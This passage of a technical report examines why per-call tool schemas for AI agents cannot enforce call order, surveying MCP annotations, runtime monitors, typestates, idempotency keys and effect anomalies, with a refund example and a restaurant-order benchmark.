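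The defaults strengthen Hosmer's point. They already describe the worst case, so a server can give a client new information only by claiming that a tool is safer. A client that acts on the claim will ask for fewer confirmations or retry more freely. A dishonest developer has an incentive to make such claims, and a careless one can make them by accident. If the shop's programmers wrongly set `idempotentHint` to true on `refund_order`, a client that relies on the hint could pay Lena twice.

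In the March post, the maintainers defend a small vocabulary and suggest tests for new fields, such as whether a client would act differently because of them. Jonathan Hefner, another maintainer, objected on this ground to an early draft of a proposal for governance annotations. The post also distinguishes hints from contracts. A field that is useful only when it is true needs enforcement, which belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the software that runs the tools. Organizations that run both the client and the server can already add their own fields under `_meta`, a general-purpose slot for extra data.

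Supporters of richer annotations point out that GitHub and OpenAI proposed trust and sensitivity annotations (SEP-1913) to address gaps they ran into while using MCP in production. Businesses that adopt MCP also tend to want more annotations than exist today. Putting the extra information in `_meta` doesn't help with off-the-shelf clients, which ignore fields they don't recognize.

Some of the proposed fields, unlike the present four, would let a client's rules depend on the trace. For example, if a tool's annotation warned that it returns untrusted content, a client could require stricter approval for every call after that tool had run. Rules that depend on the trace also matter because some tools are risky only in combination. Believing a false warning would lead to little more than a few unnecessary confirmations. But a dishonest server could leave the warning out, so its absence wouldn't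 show that the tool's output can be trusted.

I find no real disagreement about enforcement here, since the maintainers and the proposals' supporters both treat annotations as information for clients.

None of the proposals has become part of the protocol. In March, SEP-1913 and the governance proposal, SEP-1984, were drafts, and three narrower ones were at an earlier stage. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a discussion group on 20 April and listed four draft proposals: SEP-1913, SEP-1984, SEP-1862 (on checks before a call runs) and SEP-2417 (on model preferences). The group is also considering annotations that can change from one call to the next, which could let a server flag a 500-dollar refund but not a one-cent refund. The group can only make recommendations. The July version's list of changes includes no new behavioural annotations. Under the maintainers' regular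 schedule, a proposal must be final two and a half months before a release, which would be mid-January for the version planned for March 2027.

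## Why a schema for single calls cannot fix their order

A schema for single calls checks each call separately, so it cannot enforce their order, even if the schema language is made richer.

### The argument

Let V be the set of all calls that satisfy the schemas of the tools on offer, where a call is a tool's name together with its arguments. A schema validator examines each call alone and remembers nothing between calls. It accepts a trace c₁, c₂, …, cₙ exactly when

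c₁ ∈ V, c₂ ∈ V, …, and cₙ ∈ V.

A schema for single calls accepts every finite sequence of calls from V, the set of calls it allows. This set of sequences is *closed* under reordering, repetition and omission, meaning none of these changes can turn an accepted trace into a rejected one. Every call in the changed trace already appeared in the original, so it belongs to V.

The shop's rules are not closed in this way. Suppose it has three: authenticate the customer before refunding (here with `find_user`), refund an order at most once, and email the customer after every refund. Lena's correct trace obeys all of them. Each trace below uses only calls from that trace, with the same arguments:

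| Rule | Change | Schema-valid trace that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate before refunding | Reordering | `refund_order`, `find_user`, `get_order`, `send_email` |
| Refund at most once | Repetition | `find_user`, `get_order`, `refund_order`, `refund_order`, `send_email` |
| Email after every refund | Omission | `find_user`, `get_order`, `refund_order` |

Tightening the schemas doesn't help. To reject any of these traces, the shop would have to remove one of that trace's calls from V, but the correct trace contains the same call, so the validator would reject it too. For example, a schema that blocks an unauthenticated refund of Lena's lamp also blocks every other refund of it. New JSON Schema keywords would change V, but the argument still holds as long as the verdict on a call depends only on that call.

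A checker that stores only the previous call isn't enough either. *Turnslide* (2026), a paper on generating training conversations for tool-using agents, makes this point against earlier methods that sample call sequences from a graph of tools. Its example is a car whose engine starts only if the doors are locked and the brake is pressed. In the shop, a graph that allows refunds only directly after `get_order` would still accept `get_order`, `refund_order`, `get_order`, `refund_order`. To catch the second refund, the checker needs a record of the first, which came two calls earlier.

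### Ways round it

The argument assumes that the checker has no memory, that the set V is fixed, and that each call performs one step. Programmers can avoid this limit by designing a system in which any one of these assumptions is false.

A server can check that `get_order` ran first by making `refund_order` require a value that only `get_order` returns, like the `review_id` handle described earlier. The schema still accepts any string of the right form, so the server must look the value up in its records. If it checks only the form, the calls can still come in any order. A made-up handle could also match a real one. If handles ran from `rv_0001` to `rv_9999` and 500 reviews were open, a guess would match one of them about one time in twenty, though a server that also compares the order number would catch most of these. If the server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who has the handle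 can use it, so the Model Context Protocol's guidance recommends a long random value with a limited lifetime.

An order number can't replace the handle, because Lena supplies the number herself and the agent can copy it into a refund without looking anything up. The handle enforces only what must come before the refund, so it doesn't make the agent send the email afterwards.

The shop can instead bundle several steps into one tool whose code fixes their order, such as the combined refund and email tool described earlier, here called `refund_and_notify`. This fails if the program crashes between the payment and the email, or if the shop leaves the separate `refund_order` tool available. It also doesn't suit steps with a decision between them, such as asking Lena which lamp broke. The closure argument applies to bundled tools too, since two valid calls to `refund_and_notify` produce two refunds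 and two emails.

A more literal solution is to pass the whole sequence as one argument. JSON Schema's `prefixItems` keyword assigns a separate schema to each position in a list:

```json
{
  "type": "array",
  "prefixItems": [
    { "$ref": "#/$defs/find_user_call" },
    { "$ref": "#/$defs/get_order_call" },
    { "$ref": "#/$defs/refund_order_call" },
    { "$ref": "#/$defs/send_email_call" }
  ],
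  "minItems": 4,
  "items": false
}
```

Each `$ref` points to a description of one call. `minItems` rejects a list that stops after the refund, and `items: false` forbids a fifth step. With this schema, an ordinary validator can check the order. But the model has to write every argument before it sees any result, so it must fill in 4,200 cents before `get_order` has returned the price of a lamp. The program that runs the list must also follow it in order and stop at the first failure, which the schema cannot enforce.

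Finally, the host can change the tool list between turns, as in the four-stage procedure described earlier, so that V is no longer fixed. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library for this method. The programmer marks each tool with the state in which it is legal, and on each turn the library offers the model only the legal tools. The model can still try to call a tool that isn't offered, so the library rejects such calls before the tool's code runs. It also disables parallel calls, because a second call in the same reply would rely on an outdated state. In the first live run, one model stopped relying on a result once the tool that produced it was no longer offered. Sikaroudi then added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step.

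The host checks whether a tool is unlocked, and that check is only as reliable as the event that unlocks the tool. In Sikaroudi's tests, a customer message containing "yes" unlocked changes to bookings, and Sikaroudi concedes that "yes, but not that one" would have unlocked them too.

### Preconditions and effects

Researchers had ways of describing sequences of actions long before language models. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented a planning program for robots, which searches for a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. In an earlier technical note, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe each action by its name and parameters, its preconditions and its effects. The effects consist of an *add list* of facts that become true and a *delete list* of facts that may no longer hold. In this style, the shop could describe its refund tool as follows:

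```text
refund_order(order_id, amount_cents, reason)
  precondition:  authenticated(user), owns(user, order_id),
                 delivered(order_id), unrefunded(order_id)
  delete:        unrefunded(order_id)
  add:           refunded(order_id), email_due(order_id)
```

The precondition requires authentication, and the delete list prevents a second refund because the first refund removes a fact that the second would need. The email rule goes into the planner's goal, which requires `email_due` to be false at the end. `send_email` would have `email_due` on its delete list.

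STRIPS assumes that an action leaves every unlisted fact unchanged. The planner therefore doesn't have to prove those facts again after every step, but it also can't account for a side effect that the programmer forgot to list. Nilsson and Fikes also distinguish an action's description from the routine that moves the robot. A tool's description and its code can diverge in the same way.

OWL-S, a language for describing web services that its designers submitted to the World Wide Web Consortium in 2004, applied the idea to software. It describes a service's inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects, and can also combine services into sequences and branches. JSON Schema covers only the inputs and outputs.

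*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), on binding agreements between AI agents, defines exactly what a precondition adds to a tool. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that input i can take the world from state s to state s′. Adding a precondition Pre gives a new tool with

D′(i, s, s′) := Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′).

The new tool takes the same inputs and carries out the action with the same code. It differs only in the states from which it may run. Because the inputs are the same, the schema is too, so two refund tools with identical schemas can have quite different preconditions.

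Someone still has to write these descriptions. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) had language models infer preconditions, effects and risk labels for 100 synthetic tools, and used the results to choose which tool an agent saw next. When the models were given only schemas and documentation, the best model's descriptions led to the right tool at 84.1 percent of 283 steps. One problem was a calendar search that was documented as returning a list of events, while the next tool needed an event's identifier. Adding recorded runs, which showed that the search also supplied the identifier, raised the figure to 100 percent. However, the recordings came from successful runs in the same synthetic environment, and real logs may never show a rare precondition.

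Two weaknesses matter more for refunds. Without recorded runs, the models gave the right risk label to only about two thirds of the tools on average, and Babu and Iyer recommend that people review high-risk tools. Their format lists the facts a tool requires and produces but has no place for the facts it removes, so it can't show that a refunded order is no longer eligible for a refund. The program that reads the description would have to block the second refund.

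### Typestate and session types

A typestate adds an object's current condition to its type. *Typestate* (Strom and Yemini, 1986) distinguishes an object's type, which determines the operations a program may ever perform on it, from its typestate, which determines which of those operations the program may perform in a particular context. For example, a program may read a file only after opening it and before closing it. The compiler checks this before the program runs.

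Lena's refund has a small set of states:

| State | Permitted call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| New | `find_user` | Identified if the shop knows the customer, otherwise still new |
| Identified | `get_order` | Refundable if the order is hers, delivered and not yet refunded, otherwise still identified |
| Refundable | `refund_order` | Email due if the payment succeeds, still refundable if the card company declines it, unknown if no reply comes |
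| Unknown | `get_order` | Email due if the record shows the refund, otherwise handed to an employee |
| Email due | `send_email` | Done if the email goes out, otherwise still email due |

"Done" and "handed to an employee" are final states. The schema of `refund_order` is the same in every row, but the typestate permits the call in only one. Writing out the table also forces the programmers to decide what happens after a lost reply. Sikaroudi's library rejects a protocol if any state has no path to a final one, so it would reject this table if they had left out the row for "unknown". The check establishes only that such a path exists, and an agent may still fail to follow it.

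*Session types* describe both sides of a conversation. Honda (1993), in *Types for Dyadic Interaction*, built them from sending, receiving, sequencing and choice. If ↑ marks sending and ↓ receiving, the agent's side of the refund starts with

↑email ; ↓customer number ; ↑order number ; ↓record ; ↑refund request ; …

The server's type is the mirror image, with ↑ and ↓ swapped. Choices are mirrored too, so if the server can select "paid" or "declined", the agent's type must offer a continuation for each. If an agent handles only "paid", a type checker can find the mismatch before any money moves.

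Both methods rely on checking a program before it runs. A compiler can't check a language model this way, so, as Sikaroudi argues, other software has to enforce the model's side of the protocol while the agent runs.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, do this with rules about the trace. Their language has a `before` rule, which for the refund agent could read:

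```text
before(
  refund_order(order_id=id), True,
  f:find_user(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(id)) == output(f)
)
```

Here `f` is an earlier call, `output(f)` is its result, and `state` queries the shop's records. The comparison prevents the agent from authenticating one customer and refunding another's order. Some rules need `state` because the trace may not contain the relevant fact, such as which card the customer used to pay for an order.

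The system checks a call while the model is still writing it, so constrained decoding covers the call's place in the trace as well as its form. If the call would break a rule, the system goes back and has the model write a different function name or argument. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so with their models Kamath and colleagues must resample whole calls.

### What a monitor can enforce

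These checkers are *runtime monitors*, programs outside the model that compare each proposed call with a policy and the trace so far. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation.

Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next. If a partial trace breaks a rule, the monitor must forbid it even if later steps could repair the violation, because the program might stop there. If no finite number of steps can establish a violation, the monitor has no point at which to act. It can therefore enforce only *safety properties*, rules whose every violation happens at a definite step and cannot be repaired later, such as "never X before Y". It cannot enforce a *liveness property* such as "Y eventually happens", because Y could still happen however long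 the program has run without it.

"Authenticate before refunding" is a safety property. A trace breaks it at the first refund without an earlier successful `find_user`, so the monitor can block that refund. "Refund at most once" is also a safety property. A trace breaks it at the second refund for the same order, so the monitor needs a record for each order. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's theory to tool-using agents and gives the monitor a separate counter for each key, such as an order number.

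Enforcing even these two rules takes more than a correct policy. A monitor on `refund_order` doesn't detect a refund that the agent makes by writing directly to the payments database, and Schneider warns that programmers must identify every relevant operation. The monitor also can't stop an employee from refunding the lamp by hand. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine the theory to cover actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent. Some conditions, such as whether the lamp arrived broken, require a judgement that a program can't look up. Ray's exact result holds only relative to the answers the monitor receives about such conditions.

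The policy itself may contain mistakes. *Tether* (2026) addresses this by proving seven safety properties of a 24-rule policy that protects secret data, among other things. The properties hold for every finite trace that the policy allows. A language model writes each proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies it. The proofs use induction on the trace, showing that the property holds at the start and that no permitted action can break it.

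"Email after every refund" is a liveness property. After `find_user`, `get_order` and `refund_order`, the agent hasn't broken the rule yet, because the email may be its next call. Blocking the refund would prevent a refund without an email, but it would also block the correct trace. Schneider gives almost the same example, in which a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

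The shop could replace the email rule with a safety property, but each candidate leaves a gap:

| Replacement rule | How Lena can still go without an email |
|---|---|
| After a refund, permit no call except the email | The agent makes no further call |
| Send the email within 60 seconds | The monitor can halt the agent but not the clock |
| Send the email within the next five calls | The agent stops, or the monitor halts it, after four |
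| Don't end the conversation while an email is due | The agent runs out of tokens or crashes |

The 60-second rule comes from Schneider's discussion of deadlines. It is a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce it. Such monitors can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. If the rule counts calls instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, but halting the agent then satisfies the rule even if no email is sent.

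An *edit automaton* is a monitor that can do more than halt or block. It can hold actions back and release them later, or insert actions of its own. Ray uses the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the agent asks for the confirmation, but a monitor that must decide before each irreversible action cannot. For Lena, this would mean holding the refund until the agent has written the email. But the agent would then write "We have refunded 42 dollars" before the card company had accepted the payment. The monitor can avoid this problem by inserting the email itself after a successful refund, and it then does the same job as the code of `refund_and_notify`.

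A system can also check a whole plan before running any of it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) does this for agents that write a plan first. One of its example policies requires an agent in a security team to resolve or escalate an incident ticket before finishing. The system can reject a plan that leaves the ticket open and ask for another. Schneider's limit doesn't apply, because the check covers the steps still to come. The shop could also reject any refund plan without an email step, but an approved plan still leads to an email only if the program keeps running after the payment.

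## Formal models of side effects and uncertain outcomes

A runtime monitor bases its decisions on the trace, which contains only the calls sent and the replies received. If a reply is lost, the trace is the same whether or not Lena received her money. A model that covers such cases has to describe the world and the agent's knowledge of it separately.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026) build such a model in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, although their opening example involves no lost reply. An agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel to save time. Each price is within the budget and both calls succeed, but the total is 1,600 euros, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has spent 900 euros on a trip that won't happen.

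### Effect histories

The model has two levels. The lower one contains operations that the agent treats as single steps, such as `book_flight`. The upper one contains *workflows* made up of those steps, such as booking a whole trip. A workflow *commits* when the host declares the job done and *aborts* when the host gives it up. An *effect history* lists events at both levels, together with what the host learned about them:

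| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| attempt(a, ℓ) | The host makes attempt a at operation ℓ. A retry is another attempt at the same ℓ. |
| externalize(a, e) | Attempt a produces effect e in the outside world. |
| observe(a, s) | The host learns the outcome of a: confirmed, failed or unknown. |
| neutralizes(c, e) | Action c cancels effect e. |
| commit(w), abort(w) | Workflow w ends. |

An effect *survives* if it happened and nothing neutralized it. An execution is safe if the surviving effects fit the way the workflow ended. The trip fails this test because the workflow aborted and the flight survives.

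Lena's timeout has two possible histories:

```text
The shop paid                     The request was lost
attempt(a1, refund)               attempt(a1, refund)
externalize(a1, 42 dollars)
observe(a1, unknown)              observe(a1, unknown)
```

The host sees only the `attempt` and `observe` lines, which are the same in both. "Unknown" describes the host's knowledge, since the payment either happened or didn't.

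Trofimov and Novikov also argue against ranking tools on one scale from reversible to irreversible. They distinguish five properties: whether an operation is idempotent, whether another action can undo it, when its effect becomes visible, whether it gives the same result each time, and whether it *commutes* with other operations, meaning that their order doesn't matter. An operation can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, adding one to a counter commutes with adding one again but isn't idempotent, while setting a delivery address is idempotent but doesn't commute with setting a different address, because the later setting overwrites the earlier one. Commutativity is a property of a pair of operations, so a field that describes one tool can't fully express it.

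### Eight ways for effects to go wrong

The catalogue has eight *anomalies*, patterns that a safe history must not contain. Three involve an outcome unknown to the host, three arise from the structure of a workflow, and two occur when an effect interacts with someone else's actions. A *compensation* is a second action meant to cancel an earlier one.

| Group | Anomaly | Example | What the tool would have to offer |
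|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent repeats a refund after a timeout, and Lena gets 84 dollars | A way to recognize both requests as one operation |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The agent assumes the refund worked and closes the case, but Lena gets nothing | An authoritative outcome, and a way for several effects to take place together |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The agent charges Lena 42 dollars to cancel a refund that may never have happened | An authoritative outcome before any compensation |
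| Workflow | Residue | The trip is off, but the flight remains | A way to prevent or cancel the effect |
| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, and the approval is denied | A preview of the effect, or a way to hold it back |
| Workflow | Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the work had reserved and then gave up | A record of what depends on what, and control over when effects become final |
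| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible updates to the same file | Rules for sharing the file |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who can see the offer, and when |

While an operation's outcome is unknown, a host can repeat it, carry on as if it had worked, or cancel it, and each choice corresponds to one of the three uncertainty anomalies. Orphaned compensation counts as an error even if the host guesses right. If the shop did refund Lena, charging her 42 dollars restores the balance, but the host charged her without evidence that she had been refunded. A cancellation tool that first checks whether the refund happened avoids the anomaly because the host no longer has to guess.

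Better tools could have saved the trip. A read-only price quote would have let the host calculate the 1,600-euro total before booking anything. A hold that expires by itself would have kept both bookings provisional while the host calculated the total. Some tasks don't allow this caution. An agent that negotiates for someone can't learn the other side's reaction without making an offer, so it must make one before the workflow is settled. Trofimov and Novikov therefore don't treat every early effect as a fault. An early effect breaks a guarantee that provisional work stays private, but not a weaker guarantee that the host will clean up afterwards.

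In both contaminated speculation and phantom compensation, something that depended on a cancelled effect survives, but they differ in who produced it. The agent's own system sent the invitations, so it can at least send a correction. The supplier is outside that system, and no compensation by the agent can change its decision.

Trofimov and Novikov conjecture that their three groups cover every loss of control that their vocabulary can express. They have not proved this, nor that the eight anomalies are independent. The boundaries between the groups seem slightly unclear. For example, when an outcome is unknown, the host can abort without compensating, which leaves residue if the effect occurred. The catalogue lists residue under workflow, although here the cause is uncertainty.

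### What MCP annotations can express

The four MCP annotations don't fully express any of the capabilities in the table. `idempotentHint` comes closest, but no annotation lets a tool declare that it accepts an idempotency key. `openWorldHint` doesn't identify the resource that a tool shares with outsiders or specify how to coordinate access to it. No annotation corresponds to any of the other six anomalies.

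Trofimov and Novikov also find that the experimental Tasks feature of November 2025 provides only some of the missing evidence about outcomes, partly because of the lost-identifier problem described earlier.

Despite the finding about annotations, a server's programmers can still add an argument for a key or a separate tool for price quotes. But each server does this differently, and no standard field identifies the key argument to the host.

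### Why checking before a retry can fail

A *read-back* is a query made after a write to check whether the write took effect. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that using a read-back to decide whether to retry after a timeout can't work in general for a write that isn't idempotent and has no key. With a refund, for example, the agent would call `get_order` after the timeout and try again only if the order showed no refund.

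Suppose Lena's refund request times out, and that `get_order` shows refunds 20 seconds late. The agent waits a minute, checks the order, finds no refund and sends the request again. The table compares a request that was lost with one that was merely slow and reaches the shop 90 seconds after the timeout:

| Seconds after the timeout | Original lost, no key | Original slow, no key | Original slow, same key on both requests |
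|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outcome unknown | Outcome unknown | Outcome unknown |
| 60 | `get_order` shows no refund | `get_order` shows no refund | `get_order` shows no refund |
| 61 | The retry pays 42 dollars | The retry pays 42 dollars | The retry pays 42 dollars, and the shop saves the key |
| 90 | Nothing arrives | The original arrives and pays 42 dollars | The original arrives, and the shop returns the saved result |
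| Total paid | 42 dollars | 84 dollars | 42 dollars |

The agent behaves sensibly in the first two cases. It also behaves identically in both, because it has seen the same things up to the retry. Li generalizes this result. Let T be the time within which the agent's policy is certain to finish the job if the original request was lost, λ the delay before a read shows a new effect, and δ the time after the timeout at which a slow original request takes effect. Li proves that the same policy produces a duplicate for every δ greater than T + λ.

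If the original request was lost, only a second request can finish the job, so the agent must send one by time T. If the original is only delayed, every read until then gives the same answer as if it had been lost, so the agent sends a second request here too. When the original arrives, the shop pays twice. In the example, T is 61 seconds and λ is 20, so the proposition applies to any delay above 81 seconds.

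Li's condition is stricter than the proof needs. A lag in the reads makes duplicates easier to produce, because it also hides an original request that has already arrived. If Lena's request had reached the shop after 50 seconds, `get_order` would not have shown the refund until second 70, and the agent would still have repeated it at second 61. The same reasoning applies to any δ greater than T − λ.

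Without a key, the agent has two options. If the service guarantees that no request lands more than 90 seconds after the timeout, the agent can wait until the 110 seconds of delay and lag have passed, read the record, and retry safely if the refund is still missing. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The agent can also decline to retry, which avoids paying twice but leaves Lena with nothing if the request was lost. The state table for Lena's refund in the previous section uses this second option, and the case goes to an employee if the record shows no refund. The employee needs better evidence than `get_order` provides, such as confirmation from the card company that no payment is pending.

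*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure. A controller lists every situation that fits what it has observed, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. After Lena's timeout, the list would be "paid", "lost" and "on its way". The empty read at second 60 removes "paid", but the controller still blocks a retry without a key because it is unsafe if "on its way" is true. Once the guaranteed time limit and the lag in the reads have both passed, the agent can check again. If `get_order` still shows no refund, only "lost" remains and the retry may go ahead.

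Zhu and colleagues prove that the true situation always stays on the list, and that a permitted action therefore causes none of the violations the controller checks for. Both results hold only if the list included the true situation at the start and the service matches its description. Someone has to supply that description, including the possible delays, because the controller can't infer any of it from a timeout.

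### Why the same key works

Li's second proposition, illustrated in the last column of the timeline, is that if an agent repeats a request with the same key until it gets an answer, the request takes effect exactly once. This assumes that the service executes the request for each key at most once and returns the original result when the key is repeated. If the key covers a batch of writes, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped. The proposition holds whether the original request never ran, ran without a reply, runs late, ran in part or reached the service twice.

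At most one copy of the request takes effect, because all copies carry the same key. At least one does, because the agent keeps sending until the service acknowledges the request, assuming the service eventually answers. Unlike a read-back policy, this approach doesn't require the agent to work out which situation it is in.

The assumptions leave room for mistakes in practice. If the first request had no key, the service can't match it to the retry. If the network delivers a request twice and the call still succeeds, the agent sees no error, so it has to attach the key in advance. The way the host makes the key can also cause mistakes. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the arguments and a time bucket (a rounded timestamp). If a host recalculated this key for a retry that fell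 into the next bucket, it would change and Lena could get 84 dollars. If the agent meant to refund both lamps with two identical calls in the same bucket, the calls would share a key and she would get only 42 dollars.

Keys can also expire, and Zhu and colleagues count a retry as protected only while its key is valid. Suppose the shop deletes each key after 20 seconds. It saves Lena's key at second 61 and deletes it at second 81, so the slow original request triggers a second payment when it arrives at second 90. A service that deletes its keys is safe only if it keeps them longer than any request can be delayed. It therefore needs a time limit, as the read-back policy did, but the service's programmers set this one and can choose a long retention period without making Lena wait.

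Li's proposition requires the service to return the original result because preventing a second payment does not reveal what happened to the first. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) injected faults into agents' tool calls and found that, once the step that reconciles records was removed, the outcome stayed ambiguous in some cases even though there were no duplicates.

### Four limits above black-box tools

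A *black-box* tool exposes its inner state only through its ordinary replies. Trofimov and Novikov name four guarantees that no host can give in general if its tools are black boxes. They argue from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work, but each limit closely resembles one in the theory of databases and networks.

**Settling an unknown outcome.** When the host doesn't know whether an operation took effect, repeating it risks a duplicate, and committing risks a missing effect. Compensating risks reversing an effect that never happened, and aborting without compensation risks leaving an effect in place. Waiting avoids all four risks, but then the workflow never ends. Trofimov and Novikov list three remedies: a retry that returns the original outcome, a durable acknowledgement and a status query. Li's first proposition, which proves the risk of repeating, implies that a status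 query returning "No refund found" is not enough while the request may still be on its way. The service would have to establish that the request will never run.

*Distributed Recovery*, a chapter of a 1987 database textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, already describes this ambiguity: a network can't distinguish a machine that never received a message from one that received it and failed before acknowledging it. Notices of non-delivery don't solve this because they can get lost too. *The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes* (Fekete, Lynch and colleagues, 1993) proves the related result that no protocol for passing messages over a link is correct if crashes wipe its memory. Keys don't contradict this result because they depend on memory that survives crashes. The host has to store the key before it sends the request, and the shop has to store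 it together with the refund.

In a database, an unknown outcome is normally temporary because the machines involved run a recovery procedure to determine what happened. An independent tool runs no such procedure with the host.

**Making several irreversible effects happen together.** Suppose the flight and the hotel fit the budget and neither is refundable. If the host crashes for good after booking the flight, the traveller has half a trip. Databases treat this as the problem of *atomic commitment*, in which all participants must commit or all must abort. The usual solution is *two-phase commit*, and with cooperative tools it would work like this:

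1. The host asks the airline and the hotel whether each can guarantee its booking.
2. Each one saves its answer and replies yes or no. After a yes, it may no longer back out on its own.
3. If both reply yes and the total fits the budget, the host saves the decision to commit and tells them both. Otherwise it tells them to abort.

An ordinary `book_flight` tool has no equivalent of the second step, so the host can't add this protocol from outside. Even if the tools supported it, a hotel that lost contact after replying yes could neither sell the room to someone else nor confirm the booking until contact returned. Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman state that every atomic commitment protocol can block a participant in this way if communication can fail. They sketch the reason and refer readers elsewhere for a rigorous proof.

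**Conflicts between irreversible effects.** One agent emails Lena, a customer, to send the broken lamp back, and another emails her to keep it. Her response may depend on which email she reads last. A database could undo one of two conflicting transactions and rerun it, but nobody can unsend an email. The conflict has to be prevented, for example by a *mediator*, a program that allows only one agent at a time to write to a customer.

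Once a supplier has acted on an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) limits its recovery mechanism in a similar way. The mechanism covers an effect only if the system alone can modify the place where the effect occurs and can restore that place to its earlier state. A payment doesn't meet these conditions, so the system can either withhold it until the state it depends on is safely stored, or compensate for it later. Compensation reaches a state that is treated as equivalent to the original but isn't identical to it. For example, if a shop charges a customer and then refunds her, her balance is correct, but her card statement has two extra lines.

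Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) reach much the same conclusion about outside services in *Tracking State Footprints*, and propose that these services offer interfaces for staging, validating and reverting changes.

### What the models leave out

A history can be free of all eight anomalies and still be wrong. Trofimov and Novikov exclude planning errors, such as a booking in the wrong city, as well as security and policy violations. If the agent refunds 84 dollars for one broken lamp, the shop confirms the refund, and the workflow commits, then the history contains no anomaly. A refund issued before the agent looked up the order isn't an anomaly either. The catalogue mostly leaves out the order of effects within one execution, so it complements but can't replace the monitors and typestates of the previous section. It also leaves out liveness failures, such as an agent that never sends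 the email.

The model also does not cover false declarations. If a service declares that it honours keys but loses them whenever it restarts, Li's second proposition no longer applies, and the host cannot detect this from the declaration. Zhu and colleagues' guarantees also fail if a service breaks its stated time limit.

Another gap is that an agent may act on data that has changed since it read it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes a flight agent that reads a travel date of 14 June. While the agent spends several seconds writing its request, the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books a flight for 14 June. Khan formally defines this and three other anomalies, including one close to contaminated speculation, and gives machine-checked proofs that the detectors flag every history that fits a definition and no others. These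 proofs go further than anything in Trofimov and Novikov's catalogue, but they assume that a model always produces the same output from the same input. This assumption holds when the host replays recorded outputs, but generally not when a model writes a new one.

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a case that is harder to catch. A purchasing agent reads a supplier's certificate, and the issuer revokes it while the agent is still reasoning. The file has not changed, so a check of its contents passes. Under the paper's strict guarantee, everything the agent relied on must stay valid until the database has permanently saved the order. This requires cooperation from whoever can change those inputs, including the certificate's issuer.

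## Experiments that vary the interface

So far this report has explained what a schema can't guarantee. To find out how often models make the mistakes that a schema misses, and whether a different interface would prevent them, researchers hold the task fixed and change only how the model reads about its tools or how it calls them.

### Restaurant orders with and without strict mode

OrderBench, Li's restaurant test, varies only whether the provider enforces the schema. The prompt contains the schema as text in both versions. The 300 orders fall into ten groups of 30, including simple orders, orders with an ingredient removed, allergies, and requests for dishes the restaurant doesn't sell. For each order, the model must fill in the details and choose whether to accept it, ask a question, or refuse it for safety.

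Li counts an order as a *semantic success* only if the decision, the items and the customer's restrictions are all exactly right. An *unsafe acceptance* is an accepted order that should never reach the kitchen, because it conflicts with an allergy or diet or includes something that isn't on the menu. Each cell gives the percentage with the prompt alone, then with strict mode:

| Model | Schema-valid | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
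|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 83.0 → 81.3 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 → 100 | 31.3 → 30.7 | 15.0 → 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 → 100 | 31.7 → 36.0 | 13.3 → 8.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 → 100 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 45.0 → 41.7 |

Both versions used the same orders, so Li could compare them pair by pair. Strict mode made no statistically significant difference to semantic success for the three larger models (p = 0.46, 0.80 and 0.12), and Gemma's gain was significant but tiny (p = 0.03). Unsafe acceptances fell significantly for Llama (p = 0.001) and Gemma (p = 0.01). With eight tests, one or two could look significant by luck. Dividing the usual 5 percent threshold by eight to allow for this leaves only Llama's drop in unsafe acceptances significant.

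Qwen3 and Gemma each made a mistake in an output that fitted the schema. One customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen3 ordered two with avocado. Another mentioned a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order.

A longer schema could block some of these errors. A list of permitted extras would exclude the pineapple that Qwen3 accepted on a burger. A conditional rule could forbid satay noodles in any order that lists a peanut allergy, but it would fail if the model left the allergy out of the order. No schema could catch the second avocado, because another customer might want two bowls with avocado.

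The failure rates come from tests with a seven-item menu, one prompt and mostly small models. Exact matching also counts leaving out a default size as a failure. In strict mode, GPT-OSS correctly chose whether to accept, ask or refuse 98.7 percent of the time, so most of its failures were in the details of the order. Such errors can still matter, because in a shop those details include the refund amount.

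### Prose, schemas and structured error messages

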